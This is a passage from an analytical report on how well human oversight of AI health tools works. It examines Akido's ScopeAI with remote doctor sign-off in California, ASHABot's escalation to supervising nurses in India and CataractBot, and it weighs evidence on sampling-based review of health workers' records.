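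These are good reasons not to treat the ratings as evidence that patients would do better with a model than with a clinician, and Rutunda and colleagues call for field studies. PATH's *Assessing the Potential Utility of Large Language Models for Assisting Community Healthcare* describes a field study in Rwanda that uses recordings of real conversations between workers and patients. This should show how well models perform on incomplete and confusing accounts, although the recordings contain only what people said aloud.

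The local clinicians who might check the models' answers wrote lower-rated answers themselves, which is a practical problem for human oversight. Recognising a good answer may be easier than writing one, so they could still be useful reviewers, but a programme should test this before relying on it. More senior reviewers are expensive. The study paid its raters US$9.17 per assessment. Even at a tenth of that price, checking an answer would cost more than 200 times as much as generating it, and Rutunda and colleagues estimate that checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over US$13 million a year.

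## California: doctors sign off remotely on AI-guided interviews

Google's study used actors as patients, but doctors in California already approve AI-drafted diagnoses and prescriptions for real patients, some of whom they have not met. The interview software, ScopeAI, comes from Akido, a healthcare company that called itself Akido Labs until July 2026. Akido runs clinics and street medicine teams, which treat people in homeless encampments and shelters. In its announcements, Akido reports many figures about access to care, but not how often doctors change the software's drafts or how many errors they miss.

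### From the encampment to the doctor's screen

CalMatters' *Can AI help make homeless Californians healthier?* (2026) describes how a visit works. An outreach worker carries a tablet or laptop. As she talks to the patient, ScopeAI records and transcribes the conversation and suggests further questions based on the answers. When it has enough information, it proposes diagnoses, tests and prescriptions. A doctor reviews them, usually the same day, and can approve the prescriptions, change them or, if the case is more complex, arrange to see the patient.

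Akido demonstrated ScopeAI with an imaginary 56-year-old woman who had trouble breathing. According to LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier?*, which reprints the CalMatters story, the tool asked several follow-up questions. It then suggested a diagnosis of chronic bronchitis or COPD (a long-term lung disease), along with a chest X-ray, a breathing test and an albuterol inhaler.

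Those are reasonable suggestions, but heart failure can also leave a 56-year-old short of breath. A doctor in the room would listen to her lungs, look for swollen ankles and measure her oxygen. The article describes questions and answers but does not mention any measurements by the worker. If nobody examines the patient, the remote doctor has to notice that and ask for an examination before approving the inhaler.

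Accounts also differ on who conducts the interviews. CalMatters refers to outreach workers without medical training, while Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area* refers to trained medical assistants and community health workers. A medical assistant may notice without being prompted that a patient's lips are blue, so the doctor needs to know who did the interview.

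Fierce Healthcare reports that the doctor receives a full clinical report with a "justification log" of the reasons for the software's decisions. This could help her spot bad reasoning, but a log based on an incomplete interview may only make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. ScopeAI also makes a transcript. Transcripts helped the doctors in Google's study catch invented details, but neither article reports whether Akido's doctors normally read theirs.

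Many patients do meet a clinician. In Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Based Platform Supports Community Health Workers in Street Medicine Program* (2026), Matt Siegler, Akido's chief network officer, said the record helps the doctor have a more informed conversation with the patient. Some of Akido's doctors also use ScopeAI themselves in encampments. The company's overall results therefore cover more than remote sign-off and cannot show how well remote sign-off works on its own.

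### What the 99% figure leaves open

Akido claims that ScopeAI's top three suggestions include the correct diagnosis 99% of the time. LAist reports the figure without explaining how the company decided which diagnosis was correct.

If Akido used the reviewing doctor's final diagnosis as the correct answer, the test would be circular, because she had already seen the AI's suggestions. Suppose the software's top three suggestions include the true illness for 85 of 100 patients. The doctor notices four of the 15 misses and enters a different diagnosis, but accepts one of the AI's suggestions for the other 11. The software would then match her diagnosis for 96 patients and score 96%. If she were less careful and noticed only one miss, the score would rise to 99%, even though the software's suggestions were the same.

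Akido could avoid this by asking a second doctor to make a diagnosis without seeing the AI's suggestions. But if she worked from the same interview, she and the software could both be wrong because nobody had asked a relevant question. In a better test, she would examine the patient, as the medical officers did in Kano, and Akido would also use later test results and hospital diagnoses.

Even a sound top-three score would be weak evidence that patients got the right treatment. For the breathless woman, a list of COPD, heart failure and pneumonia would count as correct whichever of them she had, but an inhaler prescribed for COPD would not treat heart failure or pneumonia.

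In a July 2026 press release, Akido (2026) reports a larger test of ScopeAI on 203,000 clinical encounters, using its own framework, TAMSS, which is meant to cover everything a health system sees. Jared Goodner, the chief technology officer, argues that most medical AI is tested on selected cases that look nothing like a normal clinic day. This criticism is fair and applies to several of the experiments with written cases. But the release gives no accuracy figure for the 203,000 encounters. It reports that patients get five times more face-to-face time per visit and that ScopeAI has a Net Promoter Score of 96, which measures how willing people are to recommend something.

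Judging accuracy on real encounters also requires knowing the correct diagnosis. Usually the only diagnosis on file is the one the clinician wrote down at the time, which may be wrong.

Future Communities Institute (2026), a nonprofit that coordinates Akido's Bay Area programme, says in its launch announcement that feedback from the company's clinicians continuously improves ScopeAI, but it does not explain how the feedback works. If Akido treats a doctor's approval as evidence that a draft was right, every error she misses could also train the software to repeat it.

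### How much time a doctor has for each case

Karthik Murali, who runs Akido's safety net programmes, told CalMatters that each street medicine doctor in Los Angeles and Kern counties used to care for about 200 patients at a time and now cares for about 350. He says doctors save time on routine questions and paperwork. Siegler told Healthcare Innovation that clinicians were seeing 2.5 to 3 times as many patients as before. Murali's caseload figures show only a 1.75-fold increase, so the two may have been counting different things.

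Siegler also said that patients see their providers 2.2 times a month on average. A doctor responsible for all the visits of 350 patients would have about 770 a month, or 35 per working day. These would take nearly six hours a day at ten minutes each, or about three hours at five minutes each. This is a rough estimate, because other clinicians may share the work and some visits may be with the doctor herself.

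Even so, 35 visits a day is far fewer than the 250 to 300 that ASHAs in one Indian sector make, so an Akido doctor could plausibly read every case with some care. Whether she does depends on how much of her day the company sets aside for reviewing, and neither Murali nor Siegler gave a figure.

Override rates would be useful too, but if doctors changed only 2% of ScopeAI's plans, the plans might be very good or the doctors might be approving them too quickly. Akido could find out which by having another clinician re-examine a random sample of patients whose plans the doctor had approved unchanged.

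### A patient with scabies and no shower

Brett Feldman, director of USC Street Medicine, told CalMatters that Akido's approach would generally not work for homeless patients. He had recently treated a man with scabies, for which he would normally have prescribed a shampoo or body wash, but the man had no access to a shower. Feldman thinks an AI might not ask whether a patient can shower.

If nobody asked whether the patient had a shower, the lack of one would be an omitted finding, and the remote doctor would see only the right diagnosis and the usual treatment. The case would count as a success on Akido's top-three measure, even though the patient could not use the medicine.

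This gap is easy to fix once someone has thought of it. Akido could program ScopeAI to ask every homeless patient about washing, and a remote doctor who knows her patients live outdoors could make the same check. It is much harder to anticipate every way that living outdoors can make a standard treatment fail.

Feldman instead prescribed an oral medicine, with one dose to take immediately and another a week later. He then had to decide whether to hand over both doses and risk the second being lost or stolen, send the patient to a pharmacy for it, or try to find him again in a week. This decision is harder to put into a questionnaire, and Feldman argues that neither an AI nor a doctor who had not met the patient and seen where he lived could make it well.

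He is probably right about a doctor who sees only the report, but the outreach worker has been there too. She may know that the patient moves camp every few days, or that a friend keeps his medicines safe. Steve Good, who runs Five Keys, one of Akido's partners in San Francisco, expects workers using ScopeAI to have more time than a hurried doctor to bond with patients. A patient who distrusts doctors may tell the worker things he would hide from Feldman. This helps only if the worker can add what she knows and tell the doctor when a plan looks unrealistic.

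Mistakes are also harder to correct when the patient is homeless. Feldman points out that someone who has trouble with a medicine probably has no easy way to reach the doctor. The doctor has the same difficulty reaching the patient if she thinks of a question after the worker has left. Same-day review is therefore safer for a patient at a shelter, where staff know him, than for a man who lives by a river and has no phone.

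### When the alternative is no doctor

Akido and its partners argue that many of these patients would otherwise get no care. Akido's chief executive, Prashant Samant, says in Future Communities Institute's announcement that "the clinicians we'd need simply aren't available." A University of California, San Francisco survey cited by LAist found that nearly a quarter of homeless Californians had been unable to get medical care they needed in the previous six months, and that only 39% had a primary care provider.

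The argument is most convincing for opioid addiction. Murali told Fierce Healthcare that eight in ten of Akido's patients have a substance use disorder. Medicines for opioid addiction substantially reduce illness and death, but an ordinary appointment may be days or weeks away. Akido says it can start treatment within four hours of first meeting a patient. Siegler said such prescriptions take about 24 hours, so four hours may be the best case, but either is much faster than waiting weeks.

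Remote review may also suit this treatment fairly well, because some of the main risks are known in advance. Some of these medicines can trigger sudden withdrawal if the patient has taken opioids too recently. The software can include a question about last opioid use in every interview, and the doctor can see at once if the answer is missing, though she still has to rely on the patient's account.

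The case is weaker for people who already had a doctor. If a doctor's caseload grows from 200 to 350 and her working hours stay the same, 150 more people get care, but her average time per patient falls by 43%. The original 200 may lose very little if she has given up only typing and routine questions, but they could lose more if she examines them less often.

Akido promises the opposite: a doctor "spending more time with each patient" and five times more face-to-face time per visit. This is hard to reconcile with the larger caseloads. If a street doctor had 1.75 times as many patients, saw each one as often as before and spent five times as long per visit, she would need almost nine times as many face-to-face hours. The fivefold figure may describe other parts of the company, or it may include the time patients spend with assistants.

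Street medicine teams can also bring a more highly trained clinician to the patient. Marion Apio describes one such team in the Los Angeles News Observer. Bukola Olusanya, a nurse practitioner with St. John's Community Health, met a 53-year-old man by the Los Angeles River who had two infected spider bites and no phone or car. She examined the wounds on the spot and prescribed antibiotics. A remote doctor might have prescribed the same drugs from a photograph, but Olusanya could also press on the swelling and judge how ill he was.

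St. John's teams see about 320 patients a month. They receive about $965,000 a year in grants and other public funding, and also bill Medi-Cal, California's public insurance for people on low incomes. Akido's street programmes in Los Angeles and Kern counties run entirely on Medi-Cal payments, according to Fierce Healthcare. They may therefore be easier to expand where grants are scarce. A health department with money for either model should compare what each achieves for the same cost. Comparing remote sign-off with no care makes sense only where a team like St. John's is unrealistic.

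The critics also object on grounds of fairness. Leah Goodridge, a tenants' rights lawyer, and Oni Blackstock, a physician, wrote in the Guardian that AI companies should not experiment on homeless or poor patients. Stella Tran, who researches AI companies for a California Health Care Foundation investment fund, worries that leaving these patients out would let wealthy communities take all the benefits. But she wants safety checks and patient consent, and warns that software that works well in Los Angeles may do worse in the Bay Area. Consent is difficult when a patient's only alternative to an AI-guided interview is no care.

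### Reported results

Akido's figures for its street medicine programme changed during 2026. The early figures come from Siegler and Fierce Healthcare, and the later ones from the July press release.

| Measure | Early 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen on the first day | 65% | 53% |
| Still in care after six months | 70% | 63% |
| Emergency department use | 40% fewer visits "in some areas" | 55% lower than national rates |

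The fall in the first two figures does not show that the programme got worse, because the company may have changed its definitions (the July release refers to "same-day access") or included different patients.

The two emergency department figures measure different things. One is a fall in visits, which could partly reflect when people joined, because many may enrol after a crisis and would have needed fewer emergency visits later anyway. The other is a comparison with national rates, but Akido's patients may differ from the people the national figure covers, and it is unclear from the release whether that figure is for homeless people or for everyone.

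Street medicine may also reduce emergency visits without AI. *Impact of Street Medicine on Emergency Department Use* evaluates a team of physicians, students and other professionals who treat homeless people every week at a Chicago train station. Of their patients, 63% said they would otherwise have gone to an emergency department. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but they suggest that Akido's teams could have been reducing emergency visits before they used ScopeAI. To measure what the software adds, Akido would need to compare teams that use it with similar teams that do not.

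Future Communities Institute is helping to design an evaluation of the Bay Area programme. It has an interest in the results, because it coordinates the programme and its launch announcement already calls Akido's approach "a proven model of care". Healthcare Innovation's *A Growing Akido Calls Itself ‘First AI-Native Health System’ in U.S* lists a similarly named fund, Future Communities Capital, among Akido's investors. If the two are linked, that would be another reason to have outside researchers collect and analyse the results.

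### The doctor's approval and the FDA

MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that Akido believes ScopeAI does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, because a doctor approves its recommendations. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice.

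The doctor's approval is Akido's reason for not putting the software through FDA review. If doctors approve drafts too readily, patients have neither an effective check by a doctor nor a regulator's assessment of the product.

Akido has sometimes described a larger role for the software in its marketing than this legal argument suggests. In its January announcement, the company called ScopeAI the first AI system able to run "a comprehensive patient visit" and said that Akido "builds AI-powered doctors". By July, it was promising care "delivered by humans, not chatbots". Neither description shows who makes the decisions in practice, which depends on how often a doctor reaches her own conclusion and acts on it.

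FDA clearance would not have shown that patients benefit, either. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports on a census of AI devices listed by the FDA and the American College of Radiology up to December 2025. In that census, 97.5% of the devices had entered clinical use without a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start. Manufacturers ran 94% of the 34 registered trials, and 82% of the 34 measured diagnostic accuracy or something similarly technical. To get clearance, Akido might have had to explain what its accuracy figures mean, but a health programme would still need evidence about patients' outcomes.

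### Expansion in 2026

Akido's street teams first used ScopeAI in Los Angeles County encampments in 2023, and the tool had been used with more than 5,000 patients there by January 2026. The company was also using it in Kern County encampments, in clinics in California and Rhode Island, and with ride-share drivers in New York.

The Bay Area plans for 2026 covered Five Keys' homeless shelters in San Francisco and four centres for women and girls who are or have been incarcerated. CalMatters reported in January that use would begin in February, but Healthcare Innovation later gave March as the launch date. The partners were preparing for up to 10,000 patients. The centres had offered only health education, and ScopeAI would make medical care available there. Jessica Nowlan, president of Reimagine Freedom, a partner in the centres' part of the programme, said that many of the women had had their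 medical concerns ignored in jail and did not trust the medical system.

In July the company announced that it was extending ScopeAI across its 100 clinics, its virtual care and its street teams, with access to a population of one million. That figure includes everyone the network could serve, not only patients who have had an AI-guided interview. Akido also set up an AI Clinical Advisory Council of clinicians, patient advocates and others, which it describes as independent and as a source of external oversight. The announcement does not name the members or specify whether they can inspect the doctors' reviews or stop the company from using the software.

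## India: supervisors answer the questions a chatbot cannot

In California, Akido has a doctor approve every plan that its software drafts. ASHABot, the WhatsApp chatbot for India's ASHAs, involves a human only when it can't find an answer. This saves the ASHAs' supervisors, the auxiliary nurse midwives (ANMs), a lot of reading, but they never see the wrong answers the bot gives. When Ramjee and colleagues tried the bot in Rajasthan in 2024, the ANMs also settled very few of the questions that reached them.

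### How a question reaches the ANMs

An ASHA types or records her question, or taps one of the follow-up questions the bot suggests. The software searches a set of approved documents, and GPT-4 writes an answer from what it finds. The set began with the ASHA training manuals. Khushi Baby, the nonprofit that runs the bot, then tested the bot with 197 common questions. The bot could not answer 76 of them, mostly because the manuals did not cover the topic, so the team added more documents.

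When the search finds nothing, the bot replies that it has no answer and asks the ANMs whether they will take the question. Those who accept can answer by text or voice. ANMs have limited training, so the software waits for relevant replies from at least three of them, takes the majority answer and sends the ASHA a single merged reply. If the vote is tied, it asks more ANMs. Doctors on the research team approve anything that goes into the knowledge base.

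Merging the ANMs' replies can change their meaning. In an example from the conference slides of Ramjee and colleagues, an ASHA asks about the side effects of Antara, a contraceptive injection. One ANM replies "Nothing dont worry" and another just says good morning. The others mention irregular periods, weight gain, dizziness, stomach pain and a delay before a woman can become pregnant. The merged answer lists these effects, but it begins with a statement that none of the ANMs had written, that Antara has no serious side effects. The ASHA receives only the merged answer, so she can't tell how little support the replies gave that statement.

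### 19 agreed answers in 107 days

Twenty ASHAs and 15 ANMs in Salumbar used the bot between May and August 2024. Most questions never reached an ANM, and few of those that did received an agreed answer.

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Clinical questions from ASHAs | 1,612 |
| Answered by the bot alone | 1,348 (83.6%) |
| Forwarded to ANMs | 264 |
| Prompts sent to ANMs about these questions | 6,915 |
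| Prompts that ANMs accepted | 1,491 |
| Messages that ANMs sent in response | 788 |
| Questions with an agreed answer | 19 |

On average, each ANM received about four prompts a day and accepted roughly one in five. Even after accepting, ANMs often did not reply. One ANM sent 244 of the 788 messages, and three sent none.

Questions received an average of 2.3 replies, short of the three the software needed. Some must have received at least three, so a few probably failed because the replies were irrelevant or contradicted each other.

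When the ANMs did agree, the answer took 59 hours on average to reach the ASHA. Some very late answers probably pushed that average up, but even a single ANM's reply took 31 hours on average. By then, the ASHA had usually found an answer elsewhere. One ASHA worried that she had given infants too much iron syrup, because they moved their hands as she measured it out. The bot had no answer, so she asked a community health officer, who told her that an extra drop or two would do no harm.

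### Why the ANMs held back

Most of the ANMs saw no reason to take part. Nobody paid them for it, and it added another online task to a full day. They answered before work and at lunch, and sent nothing after 5 pm. Some complained that experienced ASHAs were asking "silly questions". The bot's suggestions may be part of the reason, because 1,040 of the ASHAs' 1,761 messages were suggested questions that they had tapped.

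The ANMs were also afraid of being held accountable. The project had told them it would pass on their replies anonymously, but some still did not want a record of what they did not know. One feared that everyone would find out and judge her. Most ANMs therefore ignored questions they could not answer instead of replying "I don't know". This makes the low response rate hard to interpret, because the logs do not show whether an ANM was too busy to reply or did not know the answer.

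Some ANMs had good clinical reasons for not answering. An ASHA asked one ANM how long a pregnant woman could safely walk. The ANM did not answer because it depended on the pregnancy, and a doctor might have prescribed bed rest. Other ASHAs asked about the dose of a medicine without saying whether it was for a mother or a newborn. In person, an ANM would have asked, but she could not reply with a question through the bot. An incentive to reply to every message might have produced more answers, but some would have been guesses.

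Most of the ANMs learned something by answering questions, sometimes after looking things up or asking a doctor, but they got no useful feedback on their replies. The bot thanked them in the same words whether they gave a good answer, a wrong one or none at all. They wanted to know whether they had been right, or at least to see what their colleagues had written. Providing this feedback would be fairly easy and might increase participation more than sending further reminders.

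### Wrong answers that nobody escalates

Before the trial, Khushi Baby's field workers asked the bot 374 questions and judged 273 of its replies accurate and complete, 17 accurate but incomplete and nine inaccurate. The bot answered "I don't know" to the other 75. Under ASHABot's rule, the ANMs would have received those 75 questions and none of the 26 with incomplete or inaccurate answers.

Three of the nine inaccurate answers came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as conflicting doses. The bot had found a source for each of those answers, so it had no basis for flagging them as uncertain. The team corrected the errors it found. If the error rate had stayed the same during the trial, about 40 of the bot's 1,348 answers would have been inaccurate.

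Doctors on the team also scored the bot's answers before launch. One scored 63 answers at an average of 94% for accuracy, and another scored 100 answers at an average of 85%. The spread of the scores suggests that the doctors gave partial credit, so 85% does not mean that 15 answers in 100 were wrong. These results are encouraging, especially as an ASHA may otherwise have nobody to ask. But the questions came from test users, and Ramjee and colleagues report no such scores for the answers that ASHAs received during the trial. They do report that ASHAs rated 96% of answers helpful when the bot prompted them for a rating, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because ASHAs often ask about things they don't know and so can't reliably spot a wrong answer.

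The bot's "I don't know" replies also made it more persuasive. ASHAs liked that it either answered or said it didn't know, and they checked its answers less often over time. They said that if the bot and their ANM disagreed, they would be more inclined to believe the bot, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry. ASHAs seem to have assumed that an answer was right if the bot didn't say "I don't know", but that reply means only that the bot failed to find an answer.

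One ASHA told the researchers that during a chaotic, crowded session she swapped the vaccines meant for a 2.5-month-old and a 3.5-month-old baby. She asked the bot, which told her she could give the missed vaccines the following month. This reassured her. She said she would otherwise have gone back to the babies' homes "again and again" to make sure they were all right.

The advice may have been sound. *DILBot*, Jain's slides on the chatbots he helped to build at Microsoft Research, gives a second version of the story, in which the babies were six and three months old and the bot replied "It is fine". Whether it was fine would depend on the babies' ages, which vaccines they received and which doses they had already had. An ANM could have asked about all of these, checked the babies and corrected their vaccination records. But the bot did not forward the question because it had an answer,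 and the project did not share ASHAs' chats with their supervisors. Without the bot's reassurance, the ASHA would also have visited the babies at home.

Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers* presents two similar cases as successes. When Mani Devi, an ASHA, saw a baby who was not gaining weight, the bot gave her the normal weight for the baby's age and advised eight to ten feeds a day. Another time, a woman told Devi that she had missed her period for two months but was not pregnant, and the bot's information gave Devi the confidence to tell her not to worry. Both cases may have turned out well. But a baby who does not gain weight may be ill, and a missed period can have causes that need treatment, so an ANM who read these questions might well have wanted to see the patients.

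The same would probably happen with the feverish boy. If his ASHA asked what to do for a ten-month-old with a cough and 48 breaths a minute, a bot that followed the manual would give her the advice for a cold. Because it would not reply "I don't know", no ANM would hear about him.

### Misheard questions

Transcription errors are easiest to catch when they produce nonsense. The bot had the question about the newborn's "slow mother-in-law" in both Hindi and English, so it recognized the error and answered the question about breathing. In another case, the software turned *vajan* (weight) into *bhajan* (a devotional song). The ANMs listened to the original recording and answered correctly. But when "BCG", a tuberculosis vaccine, became "BCC", one ANM assumed it was a vaccine she had not heard of and ignored the question. ANMs were often reluctant to play recordings in public.

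A transcription error is more dangerous when the result still makes sense. If the software transcribed "two months" as "ten months", the bot could give an answer that was correct for a ten-month-old but not for the child in question. The ASHA might not realise, because the bot showed her its transcript only when it could not answer. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) recommends showing people the transcript of any spoken question so that they can correct it. In ASHABot, this would give the ASHA a chance to catch errors that the ANMs never see.

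### Questions the ASHAs feared to ask

ASHAs might stop asking the bot questions if ANMs were allowed to read the chats, which is the obvious remedy. ANMs and doctors had scolded some ASHAs for not knowing basic facts, and older ASHAs were embarrassed to put simple questions to younger ANMs. One ASHA said she could not talk openly to a male doctor about vaginal discharge and itching, but could ask the bot. The ASHA who mixed up the vaccines gave her story as an example of a question she would not ask an ANM or a doctor, so she might have told nobody if supervisors had been reading her chats.

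The ASHAs' questions were not completely private, and some ASHAs suspected this. One typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought the male field worker who had introduced the bot was answering. Another did not ask about domestic violence because she feared a leak would expose the woman's family. Ramjee and colleagues describe the belief that someone was monitoring the questions as a mistake, yet they also write that researchers and Khushi Baby staff actively monitored both questions and answers. The ASHAs were right that other people could read what they wrote, although the purpose was not to assess their performance.

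That monitoring points to a possible compromise. A nurse or doctor outside the ASHA's chain of command could read the chats, as long as the ASHAs knew who was reading and why. The software could escalate questions because of their subject, as well as when it is unsure of the answer. Any question about a wrong dose, a mixed-up vaccine or a danger sign could go to that person straight away, even if the bot had an answer. The ASHA would still get her reply at once, and someone could phone her about the child.

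Having ANMs check every answer would not necessarily make the answers safer. One ASHA doubted the bot's advice to take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, and her ANM agreed that they should be taken at night after food. The researchers judged that the bot was right. Another ASHA reported an ANM to a doctor for giving a pregnant woman a deworming drug at three months instead of six. For questions like these, the checker needs to know more than the ANMs did.

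### Faster escalation and a much larger user base

The later version in Jain's slides sends each unanswered question to many more ANMs, starting with ten at once. If it has fewer than three relevant replies, it asks ten more after an hour and another ten after two hours, then stops trying after four hours. Software filters out irrelevant messages and checks the rest for conflicts before merging them.

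Asking 30 ANMs should help, because a question would attract between four and five replies instead of 2.3 if each ANM were as likely to reply as the 15 in the trial. But replies in the trial took 31 hours on average, so many would arrive after the four-hour limit. A single question may also interrupt 30 people, which would not reduce the overwork ANMs complained about. Microsoft says that nurses' answers reach the ASHA "within hours", which would fit the new time limit but not the 59-hour average in the trial.

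The number of users has grown quickly. *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, a Microsoft talk by Ho and Jain, puts it at more than 11,000 ASHAs in five districts of Rajasthan and Maharashtra, or about 1% of India's total.

| Source | ASHAs | Questions or messages | Average per ASHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramjee and colleagues (2024 trial) | 20 | 1,761 | 88 |
| Microsoft | 869 | over 24,000 | about 28 |
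| Jain | over 2,750 | over 26,000 | about 9 |
| Ho and Jain | over 11,000 | over 50,000 | about 5 |

The falling average does not necessarily mean that ASHAs are losing interest, since many may have joined recently. The trial is a poor guide to how much a typical ASHA will use the bot, because a field worker regularly phoned participants to encourage them and one ASHA sent nearly a third of all the messages.

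None of these later accounts gives the share of forwarded questions that ANMs now answer, so it is unclear whether the new recruitment method works. In the talk, Jain also says a pool of supervisors gets "every answer", which may mean that ANMs now see more than the unanswered questions, or may just be loose wording. Microsoft mentions plans for more AI agents to check quality. These could catch some errors the chatbot states confidently, but probably not those caused by a missing fact about the patient.

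### CataractBot: a doctor checks every answer

ASHABot grew out of CataractBot, which answers questions from eye patients and their families at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore. The patient gets an answer within about nine seconds, marked as unverified. The patient's surgeon then confirms or corrects every medical answer, and a coordinator does the same for practical ones. In the first study, *CataractBot* (2024), patients and relatives said they trusted the system because of this verification.

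Sachdeva and colleagues followed the bot for 24 weeks, during which 318 patients and relatives sent 1,992 messages. The experts marked 319 of the bot's answers as inaccurate or incomplete. Just under half of these were "I don't know" replies. The bot gave the other 174 or so, about a tenth of all the answers sent for checking, without any sign of doubt, so under ASHABot's rule no expert would have seen them.

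Most corrections added something the bot left out. Only about 8% of the corrections to medical answers changed a fact, and many of those reflected a doctor's preference. One doctor approved the advice that a patient could wash her hair ten days after surgery, while another changed it to two weeks. The bot then gave different patients different answers. Serious errors seem to have been rare, but the questions were mostly about a single routine operation. ASHAs ask about newborns, contraception, HIV and domestic violence, so the bot's mistakes could be more varied and dangerous.

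The corrections also improved later answers. Experts accepted 66% of answers in the first four weeks and 85% in the last four, as the hospital added their corrections to the knowledge base, though part of the rise may be due to a change in the questions. ASHABot had much less to learn from, since there was agreement on only 19 questions.

Experts check CataractBot's answers after the patient has read them. They took 160 minutes on average, and about half of the medical questions went to a second doctor because the surgeon had not responded within three hours. This is fast enough for advice about washing hair, but could be too slow for an ASHA deciding whether a child with fast breathing needs to go to hospital.

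Checking every answer would also take more of doctors' time. At two minutes per answer, the 50,000 questions that Ho and Jain report would take one full-time doctor about a year. But if all 11,000 ASHAs used the bot as much as those in the trial, they would send about 9,000 messages a day, and checking the answers would take nearly 40 doctors. CataractBot now reuses answers that an expert has already approved for a similar question, which would reduce the work. A programme that still did not have enough doctors to check everything would have to choose which answers they read, for example by drawing a random sample.

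## Records and patients that no doctor reviews

A doctor can learn a lot about a group of workers by reading a random sample of their records, but most of the workers' patients gain nothing directly from the check. The made-up example below, about the size of one Indian sector, illustrates the numbers.

### What half an hour a day covers

Suppose 28 ASHAs each make ten visits a day, 25 days a month, producing 7,000 records. At two minutes per record, a medical officer would need 233 hours a month to read them all, which is more than a full-time job. If she can spare 30 minutes on each of those 25 days, she can read 375 records, or 5.4%.

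Suppose also that 2% of the records contain a serious error and that she notices half of the errors in the records she reads. If p is the error rate, s is her chance of noticing an error and n is the number of records she reads, her chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p·s)^n

She has a 1% chance (2% × 0.5) of finding an error in each record. Her chance of finding none in 375 records is 0.99^375, or about 2%, so she is about 98% likely to find at least one error in the sector. But she reads only about 13 records from each ASHA, so her chance of finding an error by any particular ASHA is about 13%.

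On average she finds fewer than four of the month's 140 errors. Nearly every month, she could truthfully report that she had read hundreds of records and found mistakes, even though she had missed about 136.

She finds about 2.7% of all errors, which is the share of records she reads multiplied by s. This percentage stays the same whatever the error rate. If 37% of the records contained errors, matching the rate of mismanagement that Miller and colleagues found among children in Ethiopia, she would find about 69 errors a month and miss about 2,500. Reading twice as fast would help only if she noticed more than half as many errors per record as before.

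She could instead read all 250 of one ASHA's records, which would give her a 92% chance of finding at least one of that worker's errors. At that pace, she would need about 19 months to cover all 28 workers.

For omitted findings, s is close to zero. Nothing in the feverish boy's record looks wrong, so even a doctor with 233 hours to spare would probably miss his convulsions. Phoning families would work better, but the doctor has time for only 75 ten-minute calls a month. If 2% of visit records left out something important and the mother mentioned it in half of those calls, the doctor would find fewer than one omission a month.

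### Sampling to judge workers

Malawi's health ministry had a similar problem with HIV treatment. By 2009 more than 270,000 people had started treatment at 377 sites, and supervisors went through the records every quarter. Hedt-Gauthier, Tenthani and colleagues (2012), in *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi*, argued that these reviews took time from other parts of supervision and were unlikely to be sustainable as patient numbers grew. They considered using lot quality assurance sampling instead, a method from factories in which an inspector examines a few items from a batch (a "lot") and then accepts or rejects the whole batch.

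In a health programme, the lot might be one worker's records or the households in one area. The programme decides what level of performance is good, what level is unacceptable, and how often it will accept mistaking one for the other. Those choices determine how many records to read and how many errors to allow in them.

*Quality of care in integrated community case management services in Bugoye, Uganda* used the method to decide how many records to sample from each village health worker, with upper and lower thresholds of 90% and 70%. One rule that roughly fits those thresholds is to read 19 records and pass the worker if no more than three contain an error. The table shows how this rule would work with a perfect reviewer and with one who notices only half the errors.

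| Worker's records that are correct | Chance of passing if the reviewer notices every error | Chance of passing if she notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 99% |
| 70% | 13% | 68% |

The rule separates good workers from poor ones fairly well when the reviewer is perfect, but if she misses half the errors, about two thirds of the poor workers pass. A programme should therefore test its reviewers, for example with planted errors, before it relies on their verdicts.

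With 30 minutes a day, the medical officer could use this method to check about 20 ASHAs a month, and all 28 in about six weeks. But the result is a judgement about the worker, and it does little for individual patients. An ASHA who gets 90% of her 250 monthly visits right will usually pass, even though she gets 25 wrong.

*Performance of the Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Method Compared to Surveillance* (Bhuiya, Hanifi and colleagues, 2007) tested the method in Matlab, Bangladesh, where a surveillance system had followed the whole population for over 30 years. It covered vaccination and contraceptive use in 57 community health workers' areas. With fewer than 30 respondents per area, the share of areas classed as inadequate did not differ significantly between sampling and surveillance. This is encouraging for managers who want an overall picture, but the two methods may still have classed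 different areas as inadequate, just as register review in Ethiopia often identified the wrong children.

The value of sampling also depends on what the reviewer compares the record with. *Barriers and Facilitators to Data Use for Decision Making* reports that teams in Ethiopian health facilities pick a programme at random, such as immunisation, and compare its reported figures with the original tally sheets. This catches copying mistakes but not mistakes in the tally sheets.

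*Nationwide implementation of integrated community case management of childhood illness in Rwanda* describes a check of community health workers' registers that has the same limitation, even though supervisors look at every register. They count a register as complete if it gives each child's symptoms, classification and treatment, and as correct if the number of visits equals the number of children treated plus the number referred. The feverish boy's entry would pass both tests.

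Visiting a sample of households can reveal more than reviewing a sample of records. In Zambia's Luangwa district, community health workers survey every household each quarter. Mwanza, Zulu and colleagues used lot quality assurance sampling to verify that the workers had contacted the households (*Use of Lot quality assurance sampling surveys*, 2017). Small samples make such visits more affordable, and the supervisor can also ask questions the worker forgot.

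### Tuberculosis screening without a human reader

WHO guidance allows tuberculosis screening programmes to send people home without a doctor looking at their results. Software scores each person's chest X-ray for signs of the disease. People who score above a chosen threshold give sputum for a laboratory test, while the rest usually need no further check. In 2021 WHO recommended that programmes may use such software "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

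WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* gives the reasons. An expert group looked at three independent evaluations of three products, each set to catch 90% of confirmed cases. Accuracy varied between settings for both the software and the human readers, but the two ranges overlapped so much that the group saw little difference between them. The group also noted that many clinics rely on general practitioners with no special training in X-rays, who may be less accurate than the readers in the evaluations.

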